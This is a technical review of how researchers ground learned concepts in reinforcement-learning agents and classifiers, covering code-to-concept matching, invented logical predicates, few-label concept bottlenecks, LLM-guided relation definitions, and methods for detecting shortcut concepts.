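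| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Code 1 appears on screens with a door and on screens with an enemy, so the label "door" would be wrong on half of them. Labelling thousands more screens would not make the label more accurate. The label "door or enemy" would be accurate, but the code alone would not be enough to determine which of the two is present.

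This method can fail when features are entangled, even if the code is missing no information. In the earlier coding, one bit means "door" and the other means "exactly one of door and enemy is present". If all four combinations are equally common, the second bit looks unrelated to enemies. The researcher will find the connection only by comparing whole codes.

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) shows how many labels the matching needs for continuous variables, where renaming means that each concept is a function of exactly one learned variable. The method predicts each concept from all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes the influence of irrelevant ones to zero. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total influence. For example, if two variables have influences of 0.9 and 1.0 on the first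 concept, and 0.2 and 1.5 on the second, both concepts depend most on the second variable. The method pairs the first concept with the first variable and the second concept with the second, because this gives a total of 2.4, while the opposite pairing gives 1.2.

In the linear version of the method, the upper bound on the error is proportional to 1/√n for n labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. The number of variables matters much less. In the simplest case, with 95% confidence, the formula implies that going from 10 variables to 100 takes only about 40% more labels to keep the same bound.

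However, this guarantee applies only if the learned variables are already a renaming of the concepts and any two of the variables have a correlation below 1/14 (about 0.07). In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always level, so variables that tracked their heights would be far too strongly correlated for the guarantee to apply. Fokkema and colleagues report that their methods also work when the variables are not fully disentangled, but they tested them on synthetic data and images, not on agents.

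Labels may also help more while the codes are still being learned. In experiments with distracting backgrounds, Nikulin and colleagues found that the same labels helped far more during the learning of latent actions than afterwards.

### Training pressures without labels

Designers can add terms to the loss, or restrict the network, to make some bad codings harder to learn. A person still has to match the codes to concepts afterwards, but these methods can make the matching more likely to succeed.

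| Method | What it discourages | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: rebuild the image from the codes | Merging concepts that look different | Renaming, entanglement and the merging of small details |
| Contrastive learning: give altered copies of an image the same code, and different images different codes | Merging concepts that look different | Renaming and entanglement |
| Entropy: use all the codes about equally often | Leaving codes unused | Renaming, entanglement and some merging |
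| Separate processing: read one object at a time | Mixing the concepts of different objects | Renaming, and merging or entanglement within an object |

Latplan and DreamerV2 already use reconstruction, but it can miss small details such as the ball in Video Pinball. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for real driving scenes, because the network would need extra information, such as a box around each object, to separate a pedestrian from the background.

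Contrastive learning needs no decoder and is easier to train, but it has no formal guarantee. The designer must choose alterations that preserve the concepts. Mirroring a game screen, for instance, turns "door on the left" into "door on the right". The method also treats other images as different, so it may push two screens that both show doors towards different codes.

The entropy term needs the fewest resources of the four, but a network can satisfy it without learning anything useful. For example, it could give both doors and enemies code 1 half of the time and code 2 the other half. Both codes would then be used equally often, but neither would distinguish doors from enemies. Equal use is also the wrong target if enemies appear on only 5% of screens.

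Separate processing removed every shortcut in some of the earlier experiments, but it is possible only when designers can tell which part of the image contains which object.

Some of these methods conflict. Smoothing, for example, prevents the network from becoming certain about any concept, while reconstruction requires detailed information to rebuild an image. Smoothing also does not remove shortcuts in which the network divides its probability evenly between two wrong readings.

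### Defining symbols that a network invents

A network can also learn its own symbols during training, and a program can then work out what each one responds to. In *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025), these symbols are yes-or-no statements called "invented predicates".

An encoder turns each observation into predicates with values between −1 (false) and 1 (true). The next layer combines them with AND, and the last layer combines those results with OR to choose an action. Each node calculates

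y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|),

where xᵢ are the inputs and wᵢ their weights. The node acts as AND when δ = 1 and as OR when δ = −1. Take an AND node with two inputs that both have weight 6, so β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh gives almost exactly 1. If only one is true, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and the result is almost exactly −1. During training, the size of δ rises gradually from 0.1 to 1, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the start.

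A program then converts the trained network into rules:

1. It rounds every invented predicate to true or false.
2. It removes connections that the agent's behaviour does not depend on.
3. It changes every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, which is called thresholding, and removes unnecessary connections again.
4. It writes each node as a logical rule.
5. It searches for a minimal set of raw observations that defines each predicate.

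Baugh and colleagues tested the full method on a corridor with three doors, where the agent sees a three-by-three grid of cells. In 6 of 32 training runs, the agent did not reach the end within the step limit. Of the other 26 runs, 25 produced a logic program that finished in the minimum number of steps. One program had three rules: turn right if a₅ and a₈ are true, move forward if a₂ is true, and operate the door if a₃ is true. The search produced an easily understood definition of a₃, "there is a closed door one step ahead".

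It defined a₂ as "there is a wall in the top right corner of the view", which is not an obvious reason to walk forward. The rule presumably works because the corridor never changes and the agent sees few different views. Baugh and colleagues describe these definitions only as possible ones, so others may fit the same views but not agree with them in another corridor.

This method can reveal merging and entanglement, but it does not prevent them. A predicate that merges doors with enemies would get a definition containing "or", and an entangled one would probably get a longer definition. The definitions are readable here because the grid's cells already have names such as "wall" and "closed door". If the observations were pixels, a definition would be a list of pixel colours.

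The rules were clear enough for the researchers to edit. After changing the task so that the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it, they rewrote a few rules and converted the program back into a network. The edited network finished the new task in the minimum number of steps without retraining, whereas an ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed.

Thresholding can change what the agent does. In the one run that finished but gave no valid program, an action depended on three conditions with weights 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation, only the condition with weight 0.76 was true, which was not enough to trigger the action. After thresholding, all three conditions counted equally, so the program chose this action as well as the correct one. In Blackjack, extracting rules lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi game, the researchers could not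 train the network directly, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network's policy. After thresholding, the copies failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions.

### Adding some supervision

Concept labels during training can address renaming, entanglement and collapse at once, because they specify what each variable should respond to. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Processing each object separately reduces this number.

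Labels do not guarantee clean concepts either. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a network that learns the concept "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland and associates it with mountains.

#### How few labels an agent needs

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, tested how far an agent can reduce the number of labels. One part of their agent predicts named concepts from the image, and another chooses the action from these concepts alone. An earlier method of training such agents requires concept labels for every situation the agent meets, which came to between 1 million and 15 million labels in the five games they studied. LICORICE instead repeats three steps:

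1. It runs the current policy and keeps a random selection of screens, so that they are not all near copies of one another.
2. It trains several concept networks on the labels collected so far, and requests labels for the screens on which they disagree most.
3. It trains the agent's concept network on all the labels, then freezes it and trains the policy.

For concepts with discrete values, disagreement is one minus the share of networks that predict the most common value. If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Repeating the label collection matters because a policy reaches new situations as it improves, so labels collected early in training may not cover the later parts of a game.

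LICORICE reached nearly the same reward as an agent trained with the true concepts in all five games. It used 300 to 500 labelled screens in each of three simple games, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. In one of the simple games, DynamicObstacles, the reward fell from 99% to 58% of the maximum when the system stopped choosing screens by disagreement.

A person would have to supply many more labels than there are screens, because each screen needs a value for every concept. DoorKey, where the agent has to unlock a door, has 12 concepts, so 300 screens require 3,600 values. Pong has 7 concepts, so 5,000 screens require 35,000. Ye and colleagues took the labels from the games' code or memory as a substitute for perfect human labellers, so they did not measure how long people would take or how many mistakes they would make.

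#### Prototypes and extra tasks

Prototypes may need even fewer labels. A designer labels a few images of each concept, and the network averages their features into a prototype. For a new image, the network gives the highest probability to the concept with the nearest prototype. This resembles vector quantisation with a codebook of named entries. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues cite a result by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many deterministic shortcuts as labelling every image, provided the concepts form separate clusters. They also report that prototypes prevented all shortcuts in classifiers for digits and geometric shapes, but not in BDD-OIA.

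Training on several tasks at once can also reduce ambiguity. The network that learned from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read the four digits in 60 ways. If it must also output whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, 15 ways remain. If it must instead output the product as well as the sum, 4 remain, because swapping 4 with 5 or 3 with 2 changes neither result. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that sums and products leave only the correct reading. Training on all three tasks leaves only the correct reading.

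Extra tasks need their own labels, and it may be hard to find a natural set of tasks that removes every shortcut. In reinforcement learning, Pannacci and colleagues measured high grounding accuracies, which is encouraging evidence for this approach.

Designers can sometimes remove an ambiguity by adding a rule. In the driving example, they could specify that a red light and a green light never appear together. A network that mistook a pedestrian for a red light would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared at a green light. Adding a rule is not always possible, since a new constraint on addition would change what addition means.

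### Concepts named before training

The agent whose decision tree exposed the problem in Pong uses named concepts from the start. Delfosse and colleagues call it a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent. An object extractor first lists the objects on the screen with their type, position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and an algorithm turns its policy into a decision tree.

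In Skiing, for example, the tree chooses "right" in one situation because the horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. This threshold also discretises the distance, but its meaning is known because the distance already has a name.

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games, training each type of agent three times per game. SCoBots did at least about as well on every game and slightly better on five. However, people had removed concepts they considered unimportant from the SCoBots' inputs and added rewards in some games. In Skiing, SCoBots reached human scores with extra rewards for speed and approaching the flags, but without this guidance they did worse than random play.

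The SCoBots also received almost perfect object positions, read from the game's memory. In a separate test, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

The main drawback is that designers must choose the objects, properties and relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. Their list also lacks concepts for describing the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. If designers leave out a concept, the agent may do worse or have to express it through a complicated combination of others.

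#### Learning what a named relation means

The same relation name may also need a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, where the player rescues divers, height does not matter, and in Skiing the relevant position is the midpoint between two flags. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler et al., 2026) gives the agent the names of such relations and has it learn the definitions.

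For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and outputs a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). These numbers feed into written rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A relation's name alone does not determine what its network learns. Shindo and colleagues point out that training on reward could systematically swap "left" and "right".

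They therefore ask a large language model to write a short program with a general definition of each relation. Training compares this program with the network at points on a grid of possible distances. If the program gives "left" a value of 1 at some point and the network gives 0.9, the loss there is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the network has swapped left and right and gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The total loss is

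L = L_RL + c(1 − κt/T) · L_align,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_align is the average disagreement with the programs, c sets its weight, and t is the current step out of T. With κ = 1, the weight falls to half of c midway through training and to zero at the end, so the definitions can adapt to the game.

The agent must learn what the terms in its rules mean before it can learn which rules are useful, but it learns the terms only through the rules. Shindo and colleagues avoid this circular dependency by training in two stages. First, they remove all enemies from the game, hold the importance of each rule constant and train the relations for 10 million steps. They then freeze the relations and train the rest of the agent in the full game for 60 million steps.

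The GRAIL paper reports that, in the simplified games, GRAIL did as well as or better than agents with handwritten definitions. In the full games, there was a trade-off between earning reward and completing goals such as reaching the child in Kangaroo. The reported results are for the best of four values of c, which may make the method look more reliable than it would be in a new game. Like SCoBots, GRAIL receives object positions from the game's memory.

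The learned relations made sense for each game. In Kangaroo, they were active in horizontal bands along the platforms, and in Skiing, in diagonal areas above the flags. But "left of" in Kangaroo now means something like "left of and on the same level as", and a person who reads the rule will not know this without also looking at a map of where the relation is true.

#### Labels from foundation models

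Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, could also replace people in labelling images. Ye and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text. On 50 screens per game, its labels were wrong 13% of the time in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey, 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. Agents trained on these labels reached 88% of the maximum reward in DynamicObstacles and 83% in DoorKey, but less than 25% in Boxing, Pong and a fifth game.

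Boxing and Pong are hard tests because a concept such as an object's position can have more than a hundred possible values, and speed cannot be read from a single frame. The errors in DoorKey are more worrying because its concepts include simple facts such as whether a door is open. These errors also carried over to the agent, whose own concepts were wrong 31% of the time.

Marconato et al. cite studies by Debole et al. (2025) and Wüst et al. (2025) in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but someone would have to check a sample of their labels to find out.

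### Detecting wrong meanings

If designers know the true concepts and the rules, they can estimate the number of possible shortcuts before training. A program called countrss does this by writing the problem as a logical formula and estimating how many solutions the formula has. It cannot do this for an agent with unnamed codes unless someone first chooses a set of true concepts.

Another method, which needs no concept labels, is to train several models until they all predict the task labels well, then compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts, models that fit the task labels perfectly must have the same concepts, so a difference suggests a shortcut. With unnamed codes, the same concept will usually have a different number in each agent, so a researcher would first have to find the best one-to-one match between the agents' codes.

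Agreement between agents does not prove that their concepts are right. Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong failure in deep agents trained with two different algorithms, so comparing these agents would probably not have revealed it.

#### Models that show their uncertainty

A single network often assigns high probability to a concept even when the training labels do not determine whether it is present. Suppose a driving network's input shows a pedestrian and no red light. The label "stop" fits either concept, so the network should ideally divide its probability between them. But if it treats the concepts as independent, it cannot do this without lowering the probability of "stop", as with the two digits earlier. Training can therefore lead it to assign high probability to either concept, including the wrong one.

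A method called bears trains several concept extractors and encourages them to ground the concepts differently. One might correctly detect a pedestrian, while another detects a red light instead. Both predict "stop" with certainty, so their average does too, but the average gives the pedestrian and the red light a probability of ½ each, the greatest possible uncertainty for a yes-or-no concept. If all the extractors give a green light zero probability, so does the average. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten extractors are enough in practice.

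NeSyDM gets a similar result from one model. It begins with all concepts hidden and reveals them step by step, so a later concept can depend on those already revealed. For example, if it has revealed "no pedestrian", it can then make "red light" certain. In experiments, its uncertainty estimates and concept accuracy on unfamiliar data were at least as good as those of bears.

Neither method corrects a concept, but people can use both to decide which concepts to label first. Marconato and colleagues describe experiments in which using bears to choose what to label reduced the number of labels needed. They report tests of both methods on classifiers but none on reinforcement learning agents. LICORICE uses several concept networks with an agent, but these learn from concept labels, so their predictions differ mainly where labels are scarce. The predictions of the extractors in bears can differ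 even with unlimited data, because several groundings fit the same rule.

#### Changing codes and images

Interventions can test what a code does. In three of their games, Ye and colleagues randomly changed each concept with a probability of 20%, and the agents' rewards fell. Correcting the concepts one by one raised the rewards again. In DoorKey, the agent's action changed when only whether the door was open or closed was altered.

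This test works well for LICORICE because the policy receives only the concepts. It is less informative when the policy also receives other features, as in Zhang and colleagues' Procgen agent, or when the codes are entangled.

Changing a code shows how the policy uses it, but not what in the image activates it. To find that out, a researcher has to change the image, as Zhang and colleagues did when they erased the carrot. To test the label "door", a researcher could remove a door from a screen and see whether the code changes, then set the code on a screen without a door and see whether the agent acts as if one were there.
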